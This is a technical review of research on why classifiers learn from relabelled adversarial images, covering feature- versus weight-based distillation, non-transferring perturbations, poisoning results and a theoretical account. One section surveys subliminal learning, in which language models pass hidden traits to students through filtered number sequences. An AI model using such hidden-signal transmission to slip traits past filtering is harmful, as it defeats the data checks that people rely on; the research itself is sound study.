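Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on D_det data made with a single ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on clean test images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary classifiers with the same architectures. The architectures that were fooled more often also reached higher accuracy after training on D_det. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than estimates of its steepness.

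Ilyas and colleagues expected this trend, because an architecture that tends to learn the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50 should be fooled by perturbations of those features and should also be able to learn from them. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison, counting an attack as successful only if the other network predicted the target class, and found the same trend. This measure is stricter because a perturbation might make a network misclassify an image without making it predict the target class.

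Five points are not many, but close agreement between the two rankings would still be unlikely to arise by chance, since two unrelated rankings of five items match perfectly only once in 120 times. A more serious worry is that some architectures may be better at learning from small photographs. They would then do better on D_det and also learn more of the features the ResNet-50 had learned, including the non-robust ones. Comparing each architecture's D_det accuracy with its accuracy after ordinary training would help separate general ability from similarity to the teacher.

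This worry affects the explanation of the trend more than the argument about weights, because that argument only requires that students with other architectures learn something useful. Ilyas and colleagues also tested students with other architectures on their companion datasets, whose images they had rebuilt to match a network's internal activations, and got the same results there too.

### Similar biases among convolutional networks

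The five architectures are all convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This design favours local patterns such as textures, so the students might share features with the teacher because they all have similar biases. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this, writing that only certain architectures might be able to learn the features behind adversarial examples.

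Training vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, would show whether the trend among the five architectures extends to a different kind of network. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) compared three vision transformers with four convolutional networks on ImageNet and found that adversarial examples transferred unexpectedly poorly between the two kinds. If the trend holds, transformers should learn less from a ResNet-50's D_det than convolutional networks do.

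Students that differ from the teacher in these ways might still learn something. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that adversarial examples made with slightly robust convolutional networks transfer well to every non-robust network tested, and also to transformers. No single non-robust network had features that overlapped substantially with those of all the others. Convolutional networks and transformers therefore seem to share some patterns, but an ordinary ResNet-50's perturbations may not concentrate on them. Training a transformer on each of two versions of D_det, one from an ordinary teacher and one from a slightly robust teacher, would show how much this affects what the student learns.

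All five architectures were also trained on labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were much less useful for three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion. They call these features shortcuts specific to a way of training. This finding is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' definition, under which a feature is useful if it predicts the label. But it suggests that "features of the data" is too simple a description, because the training method helps determine which features a network uses.

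A shared bias cannot fully explain the student's accuracy on clean images, however, because a texture that both networks respond to helps on those images only if it predicts the class.

### Copying that depends on shared weights

Subliminal learning seems to depend on shared weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and the published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, a language model with a trait, such as a preference for one animal, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a student model on the rest, and the student acquires the trait.

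In a version of the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, the teacher and student were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A student trained on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred cats named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a single gradient step, which Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, summarise. Its logic is easiest to follow when the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

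1. Teacher and student start with identical weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small step on its own task, which changes its weights by $\Delta$.
2. On any input $x$, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
3. The student still has the weights $\theta_0$, so its outputs on $x$ differ from the teacher's by that same amount. One gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$.
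4. The inner product of the two changes is
$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0 .$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Since $\Delta$ points in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss, a small enough student step also lowers that loss, or at worst leaves it about the same. This holds for any $x$, whether it is a photograph, random noise or a list of numbers.

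Step 3 of the argument relies on the student and teacher having the same starting weights. If the student starts with other weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to what the teacher learned, and its derivatives differ too. The inner product can then be positive or negative. If the networks have different numbers of weights, the inner product is undefined.

### Learning digits from noise

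The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes hundreds. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the alignment lasts. They used the MNIST experiment of Cloud and colleagues, in which a student with the teacher's starting weights trains on random noise to match three auxiliary outputs that are not used to classify digits.

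The students classified an average of 55.3% of test digits correctly over 100 runs, ranging from 26% to 76%. The steps they took were almost at right angles to the steps that would have improved their digit classification, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). But the alignment was positive on about 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students matched the auxiliary outputs about as well as before. The slight alignment therefore accounted for nearly all of what the students learned about digits.

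*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports that students reached 75.2% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. A network with no distillation reached 8.4%.

Brockers and colleagues traced the failure of students with fresh weights to the class head, the final layer that turns internal activations into scores for the ten digits. The student never trains this layer, so a new random class head cannot turn the activations into correct scores, even if the student has copied them perfectly from the teacher. The figures above therefore do not show that such a student learns nothing. The student still learned to classify digits when Brockers and colleagues gave its hidden layers new random weights but kept the teacher's starting weights in both output heads, provided there were enough auxiliary outputs. It also learned when they replaced its hidden layers with a convolutional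 network. With a new class head, accuracy stayed at chance.

Students trained on D_rand and D_det don't have this problem, because their labels train the class head directly. The drop from 75.2% to 9.5% therefore overstates how much a student trained on relabelled images would lose by starting from different weights than its teacher. The failure of subliminal learning on MNIST when the starting weights differ doesn't by itself rule out that these students are copying their teacher.

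### Transfer between different language models

Follow-up studies of language models in 2026 mostly found that copying is much weaker between different models, but they differ on whether it disappears. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. An OLMo student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named cats in 1.7% of answers, compared with 1.5% before training.

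*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same for a skill, counting letters. A teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers made a student with the same base model better at the skill. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

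With more data, a small effect can appear. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. After training on these, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained with the same data and settings named cats in 57% to 80% of answers.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their original training data, or both. This let them test these factors separately. They trained each student on a teacher's number sequences, then counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

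| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of the animal among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last column covers only the students with a clear effect, so it overstates the typical rise, especially in the lower rows. Even so, transfer without shared initial weights occurred more often than expected by chance. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Among OLMo models, sharing initial weights made little difference when the training data differed. The median rise was 2.1 points with shared initial weights and 2.5 without.

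Shared weights often make this kind of copying much stronger, but it can happen without them. A student with a different architecture therefore cannot copy the teacher's particular weights from the relabelled images, but it may still learn some of the teacher's peculiarities.

### Full probabilities and single labels

Some of the disagreement over shared weights comes from differences in what the student receives. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* distinguishes soft distillation, in which a student trains on the teacher's full probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), from hard distillation, in which it receives only the tokens the teacher chose. Transfer of a hidden preference is unsurprising in soft distillation, because the preference can alter thousands of the teacher's probabilities at every position.

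Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs when students wrote the training text themselves and the teacher supplied probabilities for every possible next token. Across their Pythia comparisons, students built on the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. When the team limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply, and between Pythia models of different sizes it almost vanished in one direction. Much of the transfer between different models therefore seems to have come from outputs directly related to the preference.

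Image classifiers can learn much more than a preference from a teacher's full probabilities, even when their architecture differs from the teacher's. Raikwar and Mishra trained ResNet-18 students on noise, and the students came within about seven percentage points of their ResNet-34 teacher's accuracy. They could not have copied the teacher weight by weight, because it has 34 layers and they have 18.

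Results for soft distillation on noise show that a student can learn a teacher's function without its weights. We can't use them to predict accuracy from relabelled adversarial images, because single labels give a student less information than soft labels, although single labels were enough for Wallace's digit classifier.

### Weight-space and feature-space predictions

If students trained on D_det were mainly copying the teacher's weights, they should succeed only if they share its starting weights. A newly initialized ResNet-50 should do badly, and so should a network with different layers. There would also be no obvious reason for a student's accuracy to depend on whether the perturbations fool ordinary networks of its architecture.

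Feature-space distillation predicts that students with different starting weights and architectures from the teacher's can learn from the relabelled images, but will learn less if they tend to use different features from the teacher. It also predicts that they will learn little from perturbations that fool only the teacher.

The results fit feature-space distillation much better. In the original experiment, the student starts from new random weights instead of the teacher's starting weights, and it still reaches 43.7% on D_det. Students with other architectures also learn, and their accuracy rises with the rate at which the teacher's adversarial examples transfer to them. According to Engstrom and colleagues, a dataset that Nakkiran made from perturbations designed not to transfer also fits this trend.

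A more direct test would train two ResNet-50 students on the same D_det images, one from the teacher's starting weights and one from new ones. If the first did much better, that would suggest that weight-dependent copying can raise a student's accuracy when it shares the teacher's starting weights. Such copying still could not explain the original 43.7% accuracy, because that student did not share the teacher's starting weights.

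## Perturbations that fool one model and teach nothing to others

Nakkiran tested the prediction that students learn little from perturbations that fool only the teacher. He built such perturbations and trained students on them. Engstrom and colleagues use the results as their main evidence against the idea that a student does well simply because its labels match its teacher's answers.

### Using ten other networks as a filter

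Nakkiran thinks of the gradient that PGD follows as a mixture of two components. One changes patterns found in natural images, such as the blue that goes with airplanes. The other leads away from natural images, in a direction that happens to change one network's prediction. Ordinary PGD moves along both, and Nakkiran aimed to move only along the second, which is specific to the network under attack.

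Since nobody can read these parts off a gradient directly, the construction uses other networks to tell them apart. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 teacher, $f$, and ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights, all on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. For a picture with true class $y$ and target $t$, PGD then lowers

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

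The left-hand term is low when the teacher classifies the image as, say, a deer, and the sum is low when the other ten networks still classify it as a cat. Adding features that every network associates with deer would lower the left-hand term but raise the loss of the other ten, so PGD has to search for changes that affect only the teacher's prediction.

Nakkiran used either an L2 size limit of 2.5, with ten steps of length 0.5, or an L-infinity limit, which caps the change to each pixel value separately, of 8/255, with ten steps of 2/255. To measure transfer, Nakkiran trained another ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack and counted how often it gave the target class. The students trained on fixed-target data, as in D_det.

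| Limit and method | Teacher gives target | New network gives target | Student, true labels | Student, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, modified loss | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, modified loss | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fools the teacher almost as often as ordinary PGD does, but it rarely fools networks that were not used to construct it. Ten networks were evidently enough to represent most of what ResNet-18s have in common.

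Students trained on the modified pictures learned to give the shifted class, such as "deer" for a cat. Under the L-infinity limit, the student gave the correct class 2.5% of the time. The correct and shifted classes together made up 78.4% of its answers, leaving 21.6% for the other eight classes, or an average of 2.7% each. This student was therefore no more likely to give the correct class than a typical one of the other eight. With ordinary PGD under the same limit, the student gave the correct class about five times as often as it gave each of the other eight, on average.

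Nakkiran concludes that World 1 and World 2 are both real, since standard PGD finds features but quirks of single networks are also abundant. Ilyas and colleagues accept this in their paper and cite the result to support their explanation of transfer.

A toy dataset in the same comment shows one way that quirks can arise. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds of picture even when an attacker changes every pixel value by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the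 weakness came from memorising wrong labels rather than from any fragile pattern in the pictures.

### The argument from agreement

According to the distillation explanation, students learn from D_det because each label is the teacher's own prediction for the altered image. The same is true of the modified dataset, where the teacher predicts the target class at least 98.6% of the time. Since students do well when trained on D_det but fail when trained on the modified dataset, agreement with the teacher can't be enough to produce the accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues write that the distillation view is "unable to distinguish" the two datasets. They also take the result to disprove the one explanation they considered a real threat, that enough labels consistent with a model will recover the model.

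This result is a counterexample to that strong claim, and one is enough to refute it. The student trained on 50,000 pictures, nearly all with labels that matched the teacher's answers, yet it disagreed with the teacher on almost every clean picture.

Wallace claimed only that a student "somewhat" recovers the teacher's features. This is consistent with two explanations: the student could have learned only quirks of the teacher that don't help on clean pictures, or it could have learned something useful that other signals in the data overrode. The fixed-target results don't show which happened, because the modified loss does more than remove shared deer-like patterns.

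### The term that keeps the true class

Lowering the other ten networks' loss for "cat" can also make the picture more cat-like. In D_det that picture is labelled "deer", so the student trains on strengthened cat patterns, including non-robust ones, paired with "deer", and learns more strongly to classify cats as "deer". This alone could reduce its accuracy on true labels to 2.5%, even if the perturbation also contained something useful.

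Whether the cat patterns get stronger probably depends on the size limit. Let $s$ be a pattern that every network uses, positive for "cat" and negative for "deer", and let $q$ be a quirk that affects only the teacher. The teacher's score is $s+q$ and the other networks' score is $s$. A picture of a cat starts at $s=2$ and $q=0$, and the target is "deer". With logistic losses, the attack minimises

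$$\log\left(1+e^{s+q}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{-s}\right).$$

If the attack may move the picture a distance of 3, the minimum is at about $s=1.6$. At a distance of 4 the shared pattern stays at exactly 2, and at 5 it rises to about 2.45. In all three cases the attack mainly changes the quirk, and the teacher labels the picture "deer". At a distance of 3 the attack also relies partly on the shared pattern, which adds a little deer-like signal. At 5 it can fool the teacher without using the full distance, and the remaining movement makes the picture look more like a cat to the other networks.

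Nakkiran's limits on perturbation size are loose. Crawford and colleagues estimated that fooling an ordinary CIFAR-10 network through features it shares with other networks takes a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.38 on average, and a limit of 2.5 is more than six times that. The modified pictures therefore probably contain strengthened cat patterns, though nobody seems to have measured them.

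The shifted-label scores hint at what else the students learned. A network trained on unaltered pictures with every label moved to the next class would be an ordinary classifier with its classes renamed, and should score about 95% on shifted labels. The students scored 75.9% and 70.8%. Perhaps they relied partly on the teacher's quirks, which are missing from clean pictures, or perhaps the altered pictures were too unlike the clean ones. One could check by altering the test pictures with the same teacher and measuring how often the student gives the target class. A high score would mean that the student had copied quirks that don't help on clean pictures, and a score near chance would mean that it hadn't. Nakkiran doesn't report this test.

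Nakkiran also mentions another version of the attack that subtracts the ten networks' gradient towards the target instead of adding their gradient towards the true class. It works well for small perturbations, but the published loss is easier to optimise for large ones. A fixed-target dataset made with this version would pull the student less directly towards the shifted labels, so it would be a fairer test of distillation.

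### Random targets remove the misleading rule

Drawing the targets at random is a simpler remedy. Crawford and colleagues did this in their 2026 replication with ResNet-50s, using an ensemble (four other networks in their main experiments) to keep the perturbations from transferring. They report only clean test accuracy.

| Targets | Ordinary PGD | Non-transferring perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as in D_rand | 62.0% | 11.3% |
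| Fixed, as in D_det | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The fixed-target row has the same weakness as Nakkiran's experiment. The 7.8% could mean that nothing useful was left in the perturbation, or that the visible class overrode it.

The random-target row is stronger evidence. A strengthened cat pattern barely predicts a label drawn at random, so the student has no consistent wrong rule to learn. Any useful information in the perturbation would have faced much weaker competition than in D_det, so it should have raised the student's accuracy clearly above 10%. Instead, accuracy above chance fell from 52 points to 1.3.

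The remaining 1.3 points could have several causes. If the draw includes the true class, as in the original D_rand, both parts of the loss push towards the same class in about one picture in ten. The class patterns would be strongest in these correctly labelled pictures, which is a faint form of Goh's leakage. Crawford and colleagues also warn that some non-robust signal may survive the filter, since they think quirks and features lie on a continuous spectrum. The difference could also be chance variation between training runs.

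The fall from 62.0% to 11.3% is good evidence that the student's accuracy on D_rand depends on patterns that several networks share. The student learned almost nothing useful for clean pictures from signal peculiar to one teacher. But the other networks respond to a bluer sky as well as to imperceptible textures, so the modified loss filters out both. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the shared signal is robust, and doesn't help settle the dispute over robust feature leakage.

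A companion test could use perturbations that fool many models at once. *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors* (Cann, Colbert and Amer, 2022) reversed Nakkiran's idea to train a defence, using perturbations that raise the loss of a whole ensemble. If students learn from patterns shared across models, they should learn more from relabelled images made with a targeted version of that attack than from those made with ordinary PGD.

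### How far the agreement extends

The argument from agreement also requires the two datasets to match the teacher equally well. They nearly do on the stored pictures, but they match it far from equally on slightly altered copies.

Crawford and colleagues attacked test pictures under an L-infinity limit of 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they use as training augmentation. The teacher still gave the target class for 95.1% of the pictures attacked with ordinary PGD, but for only 3.9% of those attacked with the non-transferring method. It returned to the true class for 85.7% of the latter. Plots of the loss around individual examples are consistent with this, since a non-transferring example sits in a narrow dip, while the loss around an ordinary one curves about as gently as it does around a natural picture.

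This matters if the student trains with augmentation, as is usual, because most of the versions of each picture it trains on would then be ones to which the teacher would not assign the given label. A defender of the distillation reading could say that such a dataset records the teacher's behaviour poorly, so students unsurprisingly fail to recover the teacher from it. Training students on the stored pictures without augmentation, as Ilyas and colleagues did for D_det, would answer this objection.

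The reply preserves a more modest form of distillation, in which the teacher's answers must also hold for slightly altered versions of each picture. But it requires giving up the claim that matching labels are enough, whatever the pictures contain. Other networks are also more likely to use features that survive a small crop or a flip, so this version of distillation is close to the account that Ilyas and colleagues give.

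### When the visible class wins

In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues again cite their student trained on D_det, which scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. But Nakkiran's comment includes an ordinary PGD run in which the student scored higher on the shifted labels, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Under the L2 limit, the student scored higher on the true labels, but only by 33.2% to 27.3%.

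The size of the perturbations doesn't explain this in any simple way, because Nakkiran's were much larger. An L2 limit of 2.5 is five times the original 0.5. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by about 11 or 12 steps on the 0-to-255 scale instead of two. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has an L2 length of 1.74, three and a half times the original limit. A larger perturbation should carry more signal towards the target, but it also makes the training pictures less like the clean test pictures, which may have hurt performance.

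Nakkiran used ResNet-18s instead of ResNet-50s, and ten attack steps instead of 100. The number of steps is a plausible cause, at least under the L-infinity limit, where only about half the perturbations transferred to a new network. Later work on data poisoning, which alters training data to ruin the model that learns from it, makes it possible to check this.

Nakkiran's comment discusses training on the fixed-target pictures with their original labels, so that a cat perturbed towards "deer" is still labelled "cat". These labels are each one class back from those in D_det, so the trained network's answers should move back by one class too. Its accuracy on true labels would then equal what the network trained on D_det scored on shifted labels. The original figures imply that the new network would be right 16.2% of the time and give the preceding class 43.7% of the time, although a person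 checking its training data would find every label correct.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, ran this kind of experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 teacher, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and one fixed wrong target for each class. They used 250 PGD steps and applied augmentation during the attack. A new ResNet-18 trained on the resulting data scored 7.25% on clean images, and four other architectures scored between 6.2% and 7.2%. Nakkiran's run, with the same limit and architecture, scored 40.4%. Even at half the limit, the ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data scored only 23.8%.

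Training settings may account for some of the difference, but the most likely reason is that the longer attack put a stronger and more stable signal into the pictures. Fowl and colleagues also report that networks trained on their perturbed pictures do almost as well as normally trained ones when each picture has the label the teacher assigns it. So students seem to learn from the perturbation rather than the visible cat, as Engstrom and colleagues describe, when the attack is strong, but this does not hold for all attacks.

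This weakens the L-infinity half of Nakkiran's comparison, since the visible class already outweighed the perturbation before Nakkiran modified the loss. The L2 half starts from a better baseline, but its limit of 2.5 probably lets PGD reverse many features that count as robust when the limit is 0.5. Crawford and colleagues found that perturbations with an average length of 1.61 could fool even an adversarially trained network through features it shares with others like it. Some of the 33.2% may therefore come from features that would have pointed to the wrong class in the original D_det.

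PGD with an unmodified loss produces many perturbations that don't transfer when the perturbations are small. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each successful attack changed the ensemble's output, as a fraction of the normal difference in output between natural images of the two classes. With a limit of 1/255 per pixel value, this fraction was below a tenth for 64.3% of successful attacks. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

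The original limit of 0.5 falls between the lengths that correspond to 1/255 and 3/255 (about 0.22 and 0.65). The two kinds of limit are not interchangeable, but quite a few pictures in the original datasets may contain perturbations that have little effect on any network except the teacher. If so, the students reached their 63.3% and 43.7% mainly by learning from the remaining pictures, and an attack aimed at shared features might have taught them more within the same limit.

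## A mathematical account of what the perturbation carries

Students learn from ordinary perturbations but not from those that fool only one network. Nobody can write down exactly what the useful perturbations contain for a deep network, but Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, derived formulas for a simple enough network that describe both the perturbation and what a student learns from it.

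### From training pictures to the student's rule

The teacher has one hidden layer and distinguishes two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Its hidden units use the leaky ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the hidden layer, in infinitely small steps and for an unlimited time. The training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is tiny compared with their squared lengths.

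1. **The teacher's boundary is flat.** Spencer Frei and colleagues proved in 2023 that such a network classifies any input $z$ by the sign of
$$F(z)=q\cdot z,\qquad q=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n y_n x_n ,$$
where $y_n$ is the correct label and every weight $\lambda_n$ is positive. The template $q$ is a sum of the training pictures, with one class added and the other subtracted.

2. **The perturbation is a copy of the template.** The most effective way to change $q\cdot x$ with a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ is to move along $q$. A picture with target $t_n$ therefore becomes
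$$x_n^{adv}=x_n+\varepsilon\,t_n\frac{q}{\|q\|}.$$
Every picture gets the same perturbation, apart from its sign.

3. **The student adds up what it sees.** The student is a new network of the same kind, trained on the altered pictures with the labels $t_n$. If these pictures are also nearly orthogonal, the result from step 1 applies again, with new positive weights $\mu_n$. Substituting the altered pictures and dividing by the sum of the weights gives the student's rule:
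$$G(z)=\underbrace{\frac{\sum_n\mu_n t_n\,x_n\cdot z}{\sum_n\mu_n}}_{\text{mislabelled pictures}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\|q\|}}_{\text{perturbations}} .$$

The target $t_n$ drops out of the perturbation term because it appears twice, as the sign of the perturbation and as the label, and $t_n^2=1$. An image labelled $+1$ contains a small amount of $q$, and one labelled $-1$ contains a small amount of $-q$. Both push the student towards the teacher's rule, whatever the images show.

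To keep the algebra short, the derivation uses an attack on the flat boundary rather than on the network's loss. Kumano and colleagues derive similar formulas for attacks on the network itself, attacks that cap the change to each pixel value, and attacks that change only a few pixels.

### Two points with swapped labels

A case with two points shows how the two terms compete. Let $(1,0)$ have the label $+1$ and $(0,1)$ the label $-1$, with equal weights. The teacher's score is proportional to $z_1-z_2$, so its boundary is the diagonal line $z_1=z_2$. Now swap both labels, as in D_det. The student's rule becomes

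$$G(z)=-\frac{z_1-z_2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon\,(z_1-z_2)}{\sqrt2}.$$

The mislabelled points push the student towards the opposite of the teacher's rule, but the perturbations counteract this. The perturbations have the stronger effect once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.71), the distance from each point to the teacher's boundary. For example, with $\varepsilon=1$, $(1,0)$ moves to about $(0.29,0.71)$, which is on the $-1$ side of the diagonal, so its new label is correct by the teacher's rule.

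This example illustrates the formula but not the theorem, whose conditions would limit $\varepsilon$ to less than 0.06 here. More generally, if the points are orthogonal and have equal lengths and weights, the conditions keep $\varepsilon$ below a tenth of the distance to the teacher's boundary, so the theorem covers only perturbations too small to change how the teacher classifies any training picture. If every label were swapped, the effect of the mislabelled pictures would then always outweigh that of the perturbations.

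### Random targets and fixed targets

Random targets help because the contributions of the mislabelled pictures mostly cancel. Take 10,000 orthogonal pictures of length 1, again with equal weights, each at a distance of 0.01 from the teacher's boundary. Let the test picture also have length 1 and resemble every training picture very slightly, with an inner product of $+0.01$ for those in its own class and $-0.01$ for those in the other. A perturbation of length 0.001 then gives these contributions to the student's score, where a positive number favours the correct class:

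| Targets | Mislabelled pictures | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about ±0.0001 | +0.001 |
| All labels swapped | −0.01 | +0.001 |

With random targets, the student gives the correct answer by a wide margin, even though the attack moved each training image only a tenth of the way to the boundary. When the labels are swapped instead, the mislabelled images outweigh the perturbations ten to one.

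More data helps only with random targets. If the perturbation stays at a tenth of the distance to the boundary, its contribution shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The mislabelled pictures' contribution shrinks as $1/N$ when the labels are random, but only as $1/\sqrt N$ when they are all swapped. Kumano and colleagues prove that with random targets the student agrees with the teacher with probability at least 99.99% as the numbers of pictures and pixels grow.

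The result can fail for a test picture that closely matches a few training pictures and has little in common with the rest, because it may get the wrong labels stored with those few. The proof also assumes that a test picture's similarities to the two classes do not largely cancel in the teacher's score.

Fixed targets need a further assumption, which the team makes in an appendix. It splits each picture into a robust part $r_n$ and a non-robust part $s_n$, and assumes that the teacher uses only the non-robust parts. The perturbation then contains only non-robust parts too. If all the parts are orthogonal, every $s_n$ has length $s$, all weights are equal and all labels are swapped, the student's rule is

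$$G(z)=\sum_n y_n\left[\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{s\sqrt N}-\frac1N\right)s_n\cdot z-\frac1N\,r_n\cdot z\right].$$

The student learns the non-robust parts with the right sign once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $s/\sqrt N$, but it always learns the robust parts with the wrong sign. The two parts oppose each other in the same way in D_det, which is consistent with accuracy being lower on D_det than on D_rand.

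The appendix does not establish that the student classifies natural pictures correctly. It considers test inputs made only of non-robust parts, whereas a real picture of a cat also contains the robust parts that mislead the student. It also states without proof that the mislabelled pictures' contribution stays bounded while the teacher's score grows with the amount of data. It is hard to see why this would hold, because the mislabelled pictures still contain their original non-robust parts, and with equal weights the contribution of those parts grows exactly as fast as the teacher's score. The assumption about the teacher also excludes the case behind Goh's objection, in which the teacher uses robust features as well.

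Deep networks did learn from fixed targets in the team's experiments. On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 0.5, a WideResNet student reached 42.8% accuracy on clean images when trained on fixed targets and 77.1% when trained on random ones.

The 77.1% is harder to attribute to leakage than the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues found, because its random targets came only from the nine wrong classes. A visible cat is therefore evidence against the label "cat". For example, before the attack, a robust feature that equals 1 on cats and 0 on everything else averages 0 on pictures labelled "cat" and about 0.11 on the rest, since one in nine of those shows a cat. PGD would have to raise the feature's average on pictures labelled "cat" by more than 0.11 relative to the rest before the feature could help the student. The perturbations may do this for some robust features, but very faint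 shifts would not be enough.

### Perturbations added to pure noise

A picture of a frog labelled "horse" may have a horse in the background, which would give the student real evidence for the label. To remove such evidence, Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise. The noise is unrelated to either class, so its contribution to the student's rule tends to cancel out. They prove that, with enough dimensions and enough noise samples, the student agrees with the teacher on any given input with probability at least 99.99%. This result does not require the assumption that similarities cancel.

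Their artificial experiment used noise for the original data too. The teacher learned 1,000 random points with 10,000 coordinates each and labels drawn by coin toss. The student trained on 10,000 new noise points perturbed towards random targets, and then classified 99% of the teacher's original points correctly. With 100 perturbed points it got 65%, and with 10 it got 54%. A student trained on unperturbed noise with random labels stayed at about 50%.

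The student recovered labels that the teacher could only have memorised, so it was copying the teacher rather than generalising. The same happened in Wallace's experiment with 32 points in a square, but this experiment succeeded in 10,000 dimensions, where the perturbed points cannot cover the space densely.

The results on real image collections were more modest. All the students in this table trained on random targets, and guessing would give about 10% accuracy.

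| Collection | Noise, few pixels changed | Noise, L2 limit | Noise, L-infinity limit | Natural pictures, L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33.2% | 27.9% | 31.9% | 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26.2% | 30.2% | 26.2% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 9.7% | 77.1% |

Students trained on perturbed noise learned something about digits and clothes, but nothing about the CIFAR-10 classes. The team suggests that noise may differ too much from photographs for the student to extract features that work on them. The batch normalisation problem that Raikwar and Mishra found in distillation from noise could also contribute. Generating more perturbed noise, up to 1.2 million samples, raised accuracy in several of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST runs but made little difference in others.

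Using noise excludes background objects, but the perturbation itself can still contain robust cues, which were Goh's concern. A perturbation that pushes noise towards "7" may contain a faint version of the stroke that people recognise as a 7, with no other digit in the image to obscure it. The L2 limit for MNIST was 2.0, four times the limit for CIFAR-10, although MNIST images have about a quarter as many pixel values. The 27.9% result therefore shows that the perturbations carried information about digits, but not that this information was non-robust.

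### Wide networks and arbitrary data

Near-orthogonality is a severe restriction. The theorem requires the cosine between any two training pictures to be at most $1/(3N)$ in absolute value, which is 1/30,000 for the 10,000 training pictures in two CIFAR-10 classes. This is impossible in 3,072 dimensions, because any 10,000 vectors there must include a pair whose cosine is at least about 0.015 in absolute value. The limit on $\varepsilon$ also tightens as the dataset grows, while experimenters use the same limit for any number of pictures.

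*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, NeurIPS 2024, revised January 2025) removed both restrictions. It still covers only two classes and one trained hidden layer, but it allows the ordinary ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, and any training data, perturbation size and training time. The attack is a single step along the gradient.

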